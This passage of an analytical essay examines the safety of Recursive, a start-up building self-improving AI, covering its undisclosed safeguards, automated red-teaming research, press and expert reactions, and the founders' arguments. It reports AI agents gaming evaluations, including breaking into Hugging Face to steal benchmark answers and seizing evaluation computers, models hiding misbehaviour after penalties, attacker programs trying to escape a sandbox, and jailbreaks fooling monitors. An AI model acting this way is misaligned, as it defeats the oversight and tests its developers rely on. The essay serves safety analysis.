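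Rocktäschel's reason for automating research bears directly on oversight. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, he drew on the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with or use. Recursive wants to get past this barrier by fully automating the scientific method, starting with AI research.

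Two years earlier, Rocktäschel had argued in a co-written paper that an open-ended system must keep its results understandable to people. The two positions are compatible if the AI also explains its discoveries well enough for people to direct it. Otherwise, automation would get the research past the barrier, but people could no longer follow it well enough to direct it. At launch, Recursive described the discoveries it hoped for but gave no method for keeping people informed about them.

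When Socher discussed safety in the March interview, he focused mostly on what people or an AI might do with a finished superintelligence, such as designing a virus. He argued that defenders could use the same technology to protect themselves. He did not say how Recursive would supervise a system while it was still improving itself.

### The staged plan

The Next Web reported a plan in stages, citing "company materials". Recursive would first train a system with the abilities of "50,000 doctors" to automate AI research. "Doctors" is almost certainly a mistake for "PhDs", since GV and USVC both give the figure as 50,000 PhDs. Recursive would then run a "Level 1" autonomous training system, with a public launch planned for mid-2026.

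The levels and the date are not on Recursive's home page. The Next Web published its report on 14 May, only about six weeks before mid-2026, so the timetable was very short if the report is right. Yet Socher told the New York Times that the company would need years to build the technology its founders had in mind. Both could be true if Level 1 was a modest first stage. The reported order is still puzzling, because it puts a system equal to 50,000 researchers before the first level of autonomous training.

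It is also unclear what Recursive meant to launch. NDTV reported that Socher expected consumer applications within quarters, so the company may have been planning a product based on its research. A public product could be misused, and developers can reduce that risk by controlling who has access and what the product will do. Those controls would not reduce the risk from an autonomous training system inside the company, which could be dangerous even if the company had no customers.

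As The Next Web reports them, the levels are a schedule for making the system more capable. Its account gives no conditions for moving from one level to the next and does not explain what separates Level 1 from the level after it. A company could also use numbered levels for safety, by requiring a particular test or an outside review before each move and publishing those requirements in advance.

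The figure of 50,000 PhDs is a slogan, and nobody has a good way to measure it, but taken literally it gives an idea of how much work human reviewers would face. Recursive had a little over 25 employees, so each would have to oversee the work of nearly 2,000 researchers. Even if the company grew tenfold and assigned everyone to oversight, each person would be responsible for nearly 200. People could check only a small sample of the work themselves and would have to rely on automated checks for the rest.

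The business model adds some pressure against pausing the research. The Next Web observed that the large laboratories use AI in their research but earn their money by selling access to models, whereas Recursive was betting that "the self-improvement loop itself is the product". A developer that sells models could slow its automated research and still have something to sell, but Recursive had no product at launch, so a long pause would have stopped the only thing its investors were paying for. USVC, one of those investors, discussed the risks that the research would fail or take too long and that better-funded rivals would succeed first, but not the risk that the research would succeed and the system would cause harm.

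### Safeguards disclosed by the end of May

A promise to prioritise safety is easier to judge when the developer names the safeguards it will use. The table lists seven specific safeguards and, for each, the closest statement from Recursive's home page, the essay Clune published after the launch, or the press and investor accounts above.

| Safeguard | Nearest public statement |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | The promise to "prioritize safety", with no published rules behind it |
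| Capability thresholds | Clune's pledge to scale up safety efforts "as needed", with no test for when the need arises |
| Containment | No statement about where experiments run or whether they have internet access |
| Human approval of changes | No statement about who, if anyone, approves a new version |
| A means of stopping the loop | No statement about how a run would be halted or who could order it |
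| Outside evaluation | No statement about giving independent testers access |
| Named safety lead | None, though the home page lists automated red teaming among the team's specialities |

Recursive may have said more elsewhere, and it may have had safeguards that it did not describe in public. The most likely one is containment, because Clune's team had isolated the Darwin Gödel Machine, and people with that experience would be unlikely to run self-modifying code with no restrictions. But precautions in an earlier academic project do not commit a company to anything, and a system with far more computing power would need stronger containment than one that edited small coding agents.

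An open-ended search has no stopping rule, but people can stop it like any other program, even if the heading about "endlessly self-improving systems" on Recursive's home page may suggest otherwise. Safety depends on whether somebody would notice that the search should stop and have the authority to stop it.

A company of this size may not need a safety lead or a separate safety department, and its eight founders could share the responsibility. Some of them had worked on automated methods for finding faults in AI. OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* advertises a post devoted to the subject, but OpenAI is much larger. If the founders share the job, however, the people who most want an experiment to succeed would also decide whether to end it.

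The best excuse for the lack of detail is that Recursive had only just launched. The Decoder noted that the company had not published any concrete technical results, so outside evaluators had no system to examine. Thresholds are also hard to set before anyone knows what a system can do, and a detailed account of the containment measures could help an attacker.

Recursive could have disclosed some of the items in the table without having a product or revealing anything useful to a competitor. For example, it could have named the person with authority to halt a run, or said whether a human must approve each new version. Disclosing this early would also have made sense, given Clune's warning in 2019 that a team might recognise a runaway process only afterwards.

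## The safeguard the founders named: AI systems that test other AI systems

The most concrete safety method the founders described in May was having one AI system test another. Socher brought it up in the TechCrunch interview when Brandom asked what "open-ended" meant. His example was "rainbow teaming", from a paper Rocktäschel co-wrote. Socher said a second AI takes over the red teaming and attacks the first from many angles, which is where the "rainbow" comes from. The developers then retrain the first AI to resist the attacks, or "inoculate" it, and the two AIs can go back and forth for millions of iterations.

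In his essay, Clune named two more methods of this kind, Automated Capability Discovery and Foundation Model Self-Play, and counted them among his reasons for building self-improving AI. He had co-written the papers on both. Neither founder said that Recursive was already testing its own system this way, or that a new version would have to pass such a test before replacing the old one. Clune promised only that the company would "continue to develop such technology".

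### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapted MAP-Elites, the algorithm that found new gaits for a damaged robot. Its archive is a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, so it holds 100 test prompts. In each round, one language model rewrites an existing prompt to fit a chosen cell, and the model under test answers it. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the cell keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer.

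After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small model from Meta, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers. The researchers then retrained the model on prompts from 12 such grids, paired with safe refusals, and tested it on 300 prompts from three other grids. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model did almost as well as before on general tests of mathematics and knowledge.

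However, those 300 prompts came from searches against the old model. When the researchers ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. That was less than half the success rate of a search before retraining, but a much smaller improvement than the first figure suggests. Samvelyan and colleagues expected more rounds of searching and retraining to help further.

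Socher's account goes well beyond this experiment. The model under test stayed the same throughout each search, the researchers retrained it once, and the search ran for thousands of iterations rather than millions. NDTV went further, reporting that the method produces safety testing "far more rigorous than any human team could achieve alone". The paper's comparisons are with other automated methods, so they do not support a claim about human teams.

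Socher also told Brandom that the idea is "now used in all the major labs", but named no lab and gave no evidence. The paper links the method to one large developer, Meta, where nine of the paper's twelve authors worked. Using language models to attack other language models is an older and broader practice, which Samvelyan and colleagues trace to work from 2022. Socher's statement is plausible if he meant this broader practice, but would need evidence if he meant Rainbow Teaming itself.

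### Automated Capability Discovery

Rainbow Teaming searches only within categories that people choose in advance. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, wanted to find "unknown unknowns", meaning abilities and failures that nobody had thought to test for. Their method uses one language model as a "scientist" that examines a "subject", which can be another model or a copy of itself. It works as follows:

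1. The scientist receives a random sample of tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. It proposes a new family of tasks and writes it as a program, with instructions, specific examples and a scoring method. If the task has one correct answer, code checks it. For anything more open, a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4o gives the verdict.
3. The scientist looks for errors in its proposal, checks how easily the subject solves it and adjusts the difficulty.
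4. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
5. The subject attempts the task several times. The system logs consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a failure mode, and the task joins the archive.

Lu and colleagues ran this loop for 5,000 proposals with each of three pairings:

| Scientist | Subject | New tasks kept | Examples of what it found |
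|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | The subject solved a riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | A logic puzzle sent the subject into a loop that lasted until it reached its output limit |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | The subject ignored an instruction about which words to use in a cipher |

These models are now old, so their specific failures matter less than how much a developer could rely on the scoring. To check this, the researchers asked people with experience of language models to review tasks from the run in which GPT-4o examined itself. The reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also judged whether each answer was correct, so that their verdicts could be compared with the automatic ones.

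Lu and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of answers that both the automatic scoring and the people accepted, *FP* the number that only the automatic scoring accepted, and *FN* the number that only the people accepted. Perfect agreement would give 1. The result was 0.86, or about one disagreement for every three answers that both accepted. The formula leaves out answers that both rejected, so it does not directly measure how often the scoring catches a failure, which matters more for safety.

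The automatic scoring was slightly lenient overall, but in one case it failed GPT-4o for correctly giving 1 and −2.5 as the solutions of 2*x*² + 3*x* − 5 = 0. Agreement with the human reviewers was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult. Some of the mistakes on those tasks may have been the reviewers', since they had at most two minutes for each one. Still, the comparison gives the least assurance on the hardest tasks, and a company building superintelligence would increasingly depend on judgments of hard tasks.

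Lu and colleagues recommended using their method to supplement existing safety tests. They also suggested that models could improve themselves by training on the tasks the method generates. Those tasks would then no longer be an independent test, because a model trained on them may do well without having the broader ability they were meant to measure.

### Foundation Model Self-Play

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) describes experiments in which language models write programs that compete with each other. In one experiment, attacker programs tried to extract a password from GPT-4o mini. The attackers got past the first six of seven ready-made defences, but none beat the seventh, which combined protections from four of the others. The researchers then had the system write new defenders, which within ten rounds stopped 18 attackers that had succeeded earlier. The defenders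 also had to answer harmless questions, so they could not win by refusing everything.

Dharna and colleagues took this as a sign that an automated system would probably close holes as soon as it found them. But the 18 attackers stayed the same while the defences improved. In Rainbow Teaming, the result rose from 0.3% on existing prompts to 39% after a new search, which shows how much can change when the attacker gets another turn. The game was also easier to score than most questions about the safety of a new AI system, because an attacker either produced the exact password or did not.

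Some attackers tried to download other AI models to help them, but the sandbox blocked the downloads. The incident was minor, but it shows that developers have to contain the AI doing the testing as well as the AI being tested.

### Faults that neither tester nor judge recognises

All three methods find only faults that the tester can trigger and the scoring can detect. If the tester and the scoring have the same gap in knowledge as the system under test, a dangerous fault can go unrecorded, and the developers may take the lack of recorded faults as evidence that the system is safe.

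This overlap was considerable in the Rainbow Teaming experiment. Meta's Llama 2 70B wrote the variations and judged the answers, a chat version of the same model wrote the safe refusals used for retraining, and the model under test was a smaller member of the family. But the researchers also used GPT-4 as a separate check on the results, and they compared automatic verdicts with human ones on 100 pairs of prompts and answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time, while people agreed with each other 83% of the time, so on ordinary unsafe answers the automatic check was almost as consistent as a second person.

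The gap between automatic and human scoring was wider when the team applied Rainbow Teaming to cybersecurity, a specialised field. Automatic scoring counted every prompt as successful against all four models tested, while human experts put the figure at 80% for the two larger models. Overcounting successful attacks is less harmful than missing them, but the error came to light only because experts checked the answers.

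Automated Capability Discovery offers the best evidence that the choice of tester matters. In tests of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced more than twice as many new tasks as GPT-4o did when it tested itself, including some of kinds that GPT-4o had not proposed. Part of the difference may reflect how generously each tester judged novelty. When Lu and colleagues repeated runs with the same tester, they got much the same collection of tasks, so running one tester again is unlikely to fill its gaps. They recommended using several different testers.

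That would be good advice for Recursive. If its system tested itself, the tester would have all the same gaps as the system being tested. The company could instead use models from other developers, at least until its own system was far ahead of them. A weaker tester can still be useful because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with the equation above. But it is much harder to check whether a change to an AI system will make it less trustworthy several versions later.

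People from outside the company can help too. Socher told a conference in July that Recursive had worked with Nvidia to look for reward hacking in its first results. Nvidia is an investor, so it was not a fully independent reviewer, but it had GPU programming expertise that Recursive's team lacked.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

Test results apply only to the version tested, and reusing old tests on a new version can be badly misleading. Rainbow Teaming also reports that prompts found by a search targeting Mistral 7B worked 96% of the time against that model but only 1% of the time against Llama 2-chat 7B. A search aimed directly at the Llama model found prompts that worked 95% of the time. A developer who relied on the old prompts would have concluded that a very vulnerable model was almost perfectly safe. These were two separate models, though, and successive versions of one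 system would probably have more faults in common.

The remedy is to search again after every change, which need not be expensive. Automated Capability Discovery cost about ten cents per task, so 5,000 proposals would cost at most about $500 at that rate. Testing a modern system on long research jobs would cost far more, but probably little compared with training it. Repeated searches should work well against some kinds of drift. For example, a red-teaming search after each round would very likely have exposed the loss of safe behaviour in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' self-distillation experiment.

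The harder decision is when to stop testing and approve the new version. Brandom asked Socher how developers would know when the process was done, and Socher replied that some of these things "will never be done". That reasonably describes an open-ended search, but it gives developers no threshold for approving a version. After 5,000 proposals in the GPT-4o run, around 20% of new ones still counted as interestingly new, so Lu and colleagues knew they had not found everything but could not tell how much was left.

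If developers use test results to choose which versions to keep, the system may adapt to the tests, as Ofria's digital organisms did. If the tests never change, they may stop distinguishing one version from another. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes an "evaluation ceiling" that self-improving agents frequently reach, and a method for getting past it. Tests that develop along with the system could avoid this problem, but someone then has to check the new tests as well. That is manageable in programming, where many correct answers are known in advance, but much harder when testing whether an unfamiliar kind of AI is safe.

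### When the fault lies in the system's aims

Rainbow Teaming tests how a model responds to harmful requests, so it mainly addresses misuse. An AI could refuse every such request and still pursue the wrong goal while doing research on its own. Automated Capability Discovery covers a wider range of behaviour, but Lu and colleagues used only text tasks with a single reply, which gave the model being tested few opportunities to act on a goal.

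Retraining may even make this kind of fault harder to see. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) sets out evidence for this from lectures by Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This is a problem for Socher's idea of inoculation, because a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour can give the same test answers as one that has stopped misbehaving.

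In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a break-in that shows what can happen when models pursue a score. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #178* that a swarm of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, to steal the answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym. Christiano and Wiblin add that the agents took over the computers running their evaluation. To seek the answers, the agents must have worked out which test they were taking. A model that can do that could also behave well during a safety test and differently afterwards, although these agents did not try to look safe.

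According to thezvi, OpenAI treated the incident largely as a problem of weak sandboxes and supervision. He thinks those need fixing, but that the main problem is what the models were trying to do. He also concedes that current models make little effort to hide their intentions, and believes that developers are catching the severe incidents. On that view, AI supervision is useful now but could fail once models get better at hiding their intentions.

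The large developers expect to rely on this safeguard anyway. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that they have effectively admitted they will have to hand safety work to AI once it improves itself, because people won't keep up. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks this can work in stages. People would need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, which he considers much easier than aligning a superintelligence themselves.

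The plan depends on establishing that trust while people can still check the model's work. Reed (2026) summarises an interview with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution. Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will still work when AI goes from human-level to superhuman. Tests on small models from 2024 can't provide that evidence. Dharna and colleagues, Clune among them, left a closely related problem to future work: how to make an algorithm that keeps learning forever but produces only aligned agents.

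## May 2026: how journalists, researchers and the public responded

News reports of Recursive's launch rarely discussed safety, and few outside experts commented on the company by name. There were many more warnings that spring about self-improving AI in general. Much of what the critics said applies to Recursive, but they were mostly talking about the largest developers or the whole field.

### Press coverage

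The first articles, in April, were short summaries of the Financial Times' report on the company's fundraising. Pratty wrote one for Sifted, and The Decoder published another, *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*. In May, most reporters relied on Recursive's announcement and on Socher.

| Report | Sources on the company | What it contains on risk or oversight |
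|---|---|---|
| Pratty, 20 April | Financial Times | Nothing on risk, but a caution that the idea is at the research stage |
| The Decoder, April | Financial Times | The same caution, and a note that nobody has tested the idea over long periods |
| SiliconANGLE, 13 May | Recursive, and a post by Socher on X | One sentence about guardrails |
| New York Times, reprinted by The Star | Socher | Unnamed people who doubt that humans can leave the loop soon |
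| Brandom, 14 May | Socher | Socher's description of automated red teaming |
| The Next Web, 14 May | "Company materials" | Nothing on safety, but a question about diminishing returns |
| The Decoder, May | The announcement, and Rocktäschel | Nothing on risk, but a note that the company has published no technical results |
| NDTV, May | Socher, by way of TechCrunch | Praise for automated red teaming |

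Brandom's piece is an interview with Socher, and the others are news reports. None of the news reports quotes an independent safety researcher or mentions asking the company about safety. The reporters may have asked and left the answer out, and several of the articles are very short.

SiliconANGLE reported that Recursive would develop guardrails to stop its software from producing risky output. The article doesn't describe the guardrails or identify who promised them. Guardrails on output mainly protect against misuse. A filter might keep a chatbot from giving instructions for a weapon, but it probably wouldn't detect that a system had rewritten its training code in a way that made the next version less honest.

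The same article suggests that the system would have a lot of room to make such changes, because its experiments would cover its own code, the "harness" of auxiliary programs around the model, and the infrastructure for training and running it. By contrast, the agents in Clune's Darwin Gödel Machine could edit only their own code. Developers often build logging and access controls into the outer layers, so a system that can edit those layers might accidentally weaken its own supervision while trying to make something run faster.

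The New York Times article included the doubts of people who think today's technology is a long way from letting humans leave the loop. In the version The Star printed, their reason is that people like Socher must still come up with the new ideas. The article doesn't name these sceptics, so readers can't judge how much they knew about Recursive's methods. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), published five days before the launch, also described people as still in the loop, but added that design cycles were getting shorter. Both points are about timing. If the sceptics were right, the company had longer to prepare, but their argument doesn't address how well it would control a system that worked.

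### Comments on Recursive by name

On 4 May, nine days before Recursive launched, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited it and another start-up, Mirendil, as a sign of how much money was going into automated AI research. Writing in issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he argued that spending on this scale should produce at least some progress (Clark, 2026). He did not assess Recursive's approach to safety.

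Turing Post (2026), a machine learning newsletter, came somewhat closer. It cited Recursive's fundraising as a sign that the subject had become serious, then argued that a system that evolves autonomously needs rigorous, continuous verification to keep it tied to human safety. It called this a very hard problem because people still don't really know how these machines "think". The demand clearly applies to Recursive, but the newsletter did not examine whether the company could meet it. *Welcome to May 14, 2026*, an issue of the newsletter The Innermost Loop, presented the launch as news about money and where talented researchers were going.

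There is also little sign of public argument about the company. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one submission of Brandom's interview had two points and no comments when another website copied the post, though other submissions may have done better. Searches for reactions may also turn up Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up with a similar goal and valuation that The Star warned readers not to confuse with Recursive.

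People may have been more critical in private. Clune wrote after the launch that many people ask him why he works on self-improving AI given the risks. But he had worked on the subject for years, so some of them probably asked long before the company existed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and often criticises AI developers over safety, expressed alarm in the week after the launch about recursive self-improvement at Anthropic, rather than at Recursive Superintelligence. In *AI #169*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote "yikes" about the news that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, had joined Anthropic "explicitly to do recursive self-improvement". A reader objected that Karpathy's announcement mentioned only research and development. Another pointed to press reports that Karpathy would use Claude to speed up research on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. The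 first reader replied that this could include harmless work, such as building better safety tests.

That objection did not apply to Recursive, which had announced self-improvement as its purpose. But Anthropic had some of the world's strongest models and much more computing power, which may be why a single hire there seemed so important.

### Clark's estimate

In the same issue of his newsletter, Clark gave the most widely quoted number in the debate, a 60% or greater chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028. He gave 30% for 2027. He used the phrase to mean an AI system powerful enough to plausibly build its own successor autonomously. He told Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that if anything he expected the trend to speed up.

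Clark was estimating the chance that any developer would succeed, but readers could easily take his estimate as a forecast about Recursive because The Next Web cited it in an article on the company. His definition also requires only one successor, whereas Recursive's plan needs each new version to be better than the last for many generations. The chance of that by 2028 must be lower than the chance of a single success, and the chance that Recursive would be the one to do it is lower still.

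Clark expected a smaller model to train its successor within a year or two, before anyone managed it with a frontier model, because frontier models cost far more and take many people to build. This part of his forecast fits the company better, since a start-up with $650 million could attempt it with a smaller model.

Clark arrived at 60% by judgment, after looking at many public test results. He acknowledged that each test has its own flaws and put more weight on the overall trend. These are some of the results he used:

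| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench) | About 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, spring 2026 |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench, hardest tasks) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Building systems for 75 machine-learning contests (MLE-bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |

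The last row is a task that Anthropic gives its own models. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

AI did less well on PostTrainBench, which tests whether it can take a small model with only basic training and train it further to do well on a benchmark. This task is closer to what a self-improving system would have to do than repairing software is. The best systems scored between 25% and 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had trained.

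A computer can calculate the scores for all of these tasks. Clark similarly thought programming AI chips was unusually suitable for automation because the results are easy to verify. High scores on such tasks are good evidence that AI can do much of the engineering, but little evidence of whether it could tell that a new version of itself was trustworthy.

Clark did include one example from safety research. A team of AI agents at Anthropic beat a human-designed method for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. But the experiment was small, and the agents' techniques did not carry over to a model in production.

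He cited creativity as his reason for not expecting full automation in 2027. But he argued that most AI research consists of making a system larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and repeating. An AI that was good at this routine work could keep improving itself without radical ideas, though more slowly than with them. This partly answers the sceptics in the New York Times, because people may not be needed for every further advance even if they have supplied the important ideas so far.

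Clark thought there was still little evidence that AI could be original. He described a project in which researchers had a Google model work on about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, one of which the researchers considered interesting. Within weeks, a general-purpose OpenAI model provided a much better example by disproving an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points, among a given number of points on a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Mowshowitz called it the first truly impressive mathematical result to come from an AI. Success in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to AI research, because a proof can be checked line by line, while testing a new research idea may require an expensive training run. But it does make the claim that people must supply the new ideas seem much less convincing.

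Clark called his view reluctant and wasn't sure society was ready for the consequences. He works for a company that is trying to automate research, so he has an interest in how people see its progress, but the evidence in his essay came mainly from public sources.

### Errors that compound

Clark quantified the worry about inherited faults. If a method for aligning each new version works with probability *p*, each generation's success is independent of the others, and nobody repairs a failure, then the chance that alignment survives *n* generations is *p*ⁿ. For a method that works 99.9% of the time, that chance is about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500.

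This simple model leaves out checks. If testing caught and corrected nine out of ten failures, the failure rate per generation would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and the chance of getting through 500 generations would rise to about 95%. But real failures probably wouldn't be independent. A misaligned version would help to design the next one and might also help to run the tests, so one failure could make others more likely.

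Nobody knows the value of *p* for a real alignment method, so we can't use the calculation to estimate how likely a disaster is. It does show why the number of generations matters. A company that replaced its system every day would reach 500 generations in under a year and a half, while one that replaced it twice a year would need 250 years. Recursive had not said how often it expected to replace its system.

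Clark also worried that as AI contributes more of the ideas for how to train AI, the training process may change so much that people no longer have good intuitions about it. Safety researchers would then have to understand both an unfamiliar system and the unfamiliar process that produced it, and their earlier experience might be a poor guide to either. This concern applies especially well to a company searching for new methods.

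In the week after the launch, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, published a report on the risk from AI agents inside the companies that develop them, covering February and March 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that the models did not yet have the means, motive and opportunity to cause major harm, but that it was not clear this would remain true for much longer. Basic jailbreaks, tricks for getting round an AI system's restrictions, very reliably fooled the companies' monitors. In one case, a bug had left subagents (helpers that do parts of an agent's work) unmonitored.

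The report was fairly reassuring about the present. Review by users or routine monitoring could have caught all the hostile actions METR saw, and none involved active opposition to the developers. Mowshowitz considered such internal danger the least appreciated kind. Recursive had no public product when it launched, so nearly all the risk from its work would have been internal.

### The dispute over the ICLR workshop

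Some critics objected to doing the research in this way at all. In April, researchers held a workshop on recursive self-improvement at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference. The organisers had expected more than 500 people. Before the event, the online magazine Foom asked whether they were paying enough attention to safety. The article also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a common subject.

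David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and the research institute Mila, told Foom that the work was "unconscionable". He complained that researchers were treating self-improvement like an obscure mathematics problem, which he thought showed how little the field cared about its effect on society. Mingchen Zhuge of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, the workshop's main contact, agreed that the organisers could make the emphasis on safety clearer. But Zhuge thought the field was at an early stage and wanted to encourage a broad range of methods. Zhuge said research on the safety of self-improvement would be "very welcome".

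Zhuge's reply is reasonable for small experiments that could do little damage if they went wrong. It is weaker as a general policy, because companies later scale up the methods that researchers develop early on. Clune also warned in 2019 that a team might recognise a runaway process only after it had started. Some safety work therefore has to come before the methods succeed, and an open invitation doesn't ensure that anybody will do it.

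Turing Post reported that the workshop's account of the field included safety questions about how alignment, evaluation and rollback (returning to an earlier version) should work. Foom complained that the proposal and website gave safety little space, so both descriptions could be accurate.

Foom also identified a problem for the critics: researchers have mostly not revised the classic arguments about an intelligence explosion to fit the way people now develop AI. The proposed methods of self-improvement also differ widely. A system that rewrites its instructions may need different safeguards from one that retrains its underlying model, so a general condemnation of self-improvement gives a company like Recursive little guidance. Krueger's criticism was about the field and predated the company's launch. The copied post had attracted no comments on the forum.

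Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had expressed similar disbelief about the big developers. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, published in March, quotes her view that their attempt to fully automate AI research "deserves a 'what the fuck' reaction". She was speaking of the wealthiest companies in the world, but her objection might also apply to Recursive, a start-up with the same aim and much less money.

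Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, was more worried that political institutions could not adapt in time if major advances came every few weeks and then every few days. He wanted policymakers to start by demanding data from AI companies on how much of their research they had already automated. Anthropic had admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the company's own thresholds for automated research.

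This was one of the more practical proposals of the spring, and it would suit Recursive well. A company can count the experiments its system chose, or the changes it adopted without a person's approval, long before it has a superintelligence to evaluate. These figures would show outsiders how quickly the system was taking over decisions from people, though they wouldn't prove that the work was safe.

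Politicians and the public were also beginning to take up the subject, as part of a response to AI in general. In *AI #169*, Mowshowitz reported that 35 members of the US Congress had urged the White House to act on several AI threats, including automated AI research, and had asked for a system to monitor sudden jumps in capability. Transformer had reported in March that a new coalition of protesters had held London's biggest march on AI up to that time.

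### Diminishing returns

A common reply to fears of runaway AI is that each cycle of improvement may bring a smaller gain than the last. The Next Web raised this possibility about Recursive, though mainly in asking whether the investors' bet would pay off. If gains did shrink this way, Chan and colleagues' *r* would be below 1 and progress would fade.

If each cycle of self-improvement yields a smaller gain than the last, the total improvement depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose the first cycle makes a system 10% better at research. If each later gain is half the one before, the system levels off at about 21% better than it started, however many cycles it runs. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, it levels off at about 2.7 times its original ability. Neither case is an explosion, but the second could still be dangerous if the system started out close to the level of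 the best human researchers.

The essay *Lossy self-improvement* gives a reason to expect disappointing gains. It discusses "autoresearch", a small program Karpathy released in March. As Turing Post describes it, an AI agent edits the code that trains a language model, runs a five-minute experiment, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it was not trained on. Karpathy still chooses the measure of success, the budget and the initial research plan.

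This works well when a single number captures the goal. However, the essay argues that there has long been a gap between how accurate models are on paper and how productive people find them. Prediction error will keep falling as developers scale up training, but nobody knows whether the later reductions will be worth much. The essay grants that the problem is smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, because developers can often use the same tasks to measure its performance directly.

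This is a serious difficulty for Recursive, because its system would need an automatic way to recognise progress, but it is less reassuring as an argument about safety. A loop that keeps raising a score without making the system more useful is already moving away from what its developers want, and the same could happen with a safety score. Diminishing returns would give people more time to examine each new version, which helps with the worry about speed, but would not remove a fault introduced in an earlier cycle.

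## May 2026: the founders' arguments for going ahead

Two of Recursive's founders also publicly explained why they thought people should build superintelligence at all. Clune did so in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, an undated essay that was on his website by 19 May, six days after the launch. Socher had made his case in the March interview with Thought Economics and in a short essay that was online by the end of April. Clune calls the risks "tremendous" but argues for going ahead anyway, whereas Socher argues that superintelligence will favour defenders and so reduce some of the dangers people fear most.

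### Clune's essay

Clune tells readers who worry about self-improving AI, "I am one of you". He writes that he has thought about the question for over a decade and lost sleep over it many nights. He cites his earlier papers on the dangers of open-ended algorithms and mentions advising governments in the United States, Canada and Europe on AI risk.

He then gives three reasons for doing the work. The last column of the table adds a premise that each argument needs but that he doesn't state.

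| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Unstated premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Superintelligence could cure all diseases and create abundance. The risks are real, but the benefits will probably outweigh them. | The technology is worth building. | Waiting would not lead to a better result. |
| Inevitability | Humanity will build self-improving AI one way or another. People who care about safety can make it safer. | Careful people should help to build it. | Their care removes more risk than their work adds. |
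| Safer methods | Open-ended algorithms can find faults in AI systems and help to patch them. | These algorithms and recursive self-improvement can make AI development safer. | Developers need self-improving AI to get this benefit. |

Clune uses "I" when he weighs the benefits and when he calls the technology inevitable, so his co-founders may not share those views. He uses "we" when he promises that Recursive will prioritise safety and alignment, increase those efforts "as needed", and do its utmost to steward the technology in a way that benefits humanity. By mentioning alignment, the essay goes slightly further than the safety passage on the company's home page, because it covers the system's own aims as well as misuse. But it does not commit Recursive to a budget, an outside check or any circumstance in which the company would stop.

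### Benefits against risks

Clune hopes that superintelligence will save children from leukaemia and older people from Alzheimer's disease, give everyone a nearly free personal education, and provide resources without ruining ecosystems. He expects "massive disruption" on the way and thinks society must completely rethink how it shares resources. According to its publisher, Socher's book *The Eureka Machine* (2026) predicts a century's worth of breakthroughs in the next decade.

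These would be enormous benefits, and anyone who opposes the work has to consider what people would lose without them. But Clune says only that the benefits are "more likely" to outweigh the risks, without estimating how large or how probable the risks are. That isn't enough if the worst outcome is irreversible. A gamble with a 90% chance of ending all disease and a 10% chance of killing everyone would probably turn out well, but few people would accept it.

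The essay also leaves out the option of building the technology later. About 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of a world population of around eight billion. On the very generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lose that many lives. If the extra year lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, waiting would save more lives than it lost, even without counting future generations.

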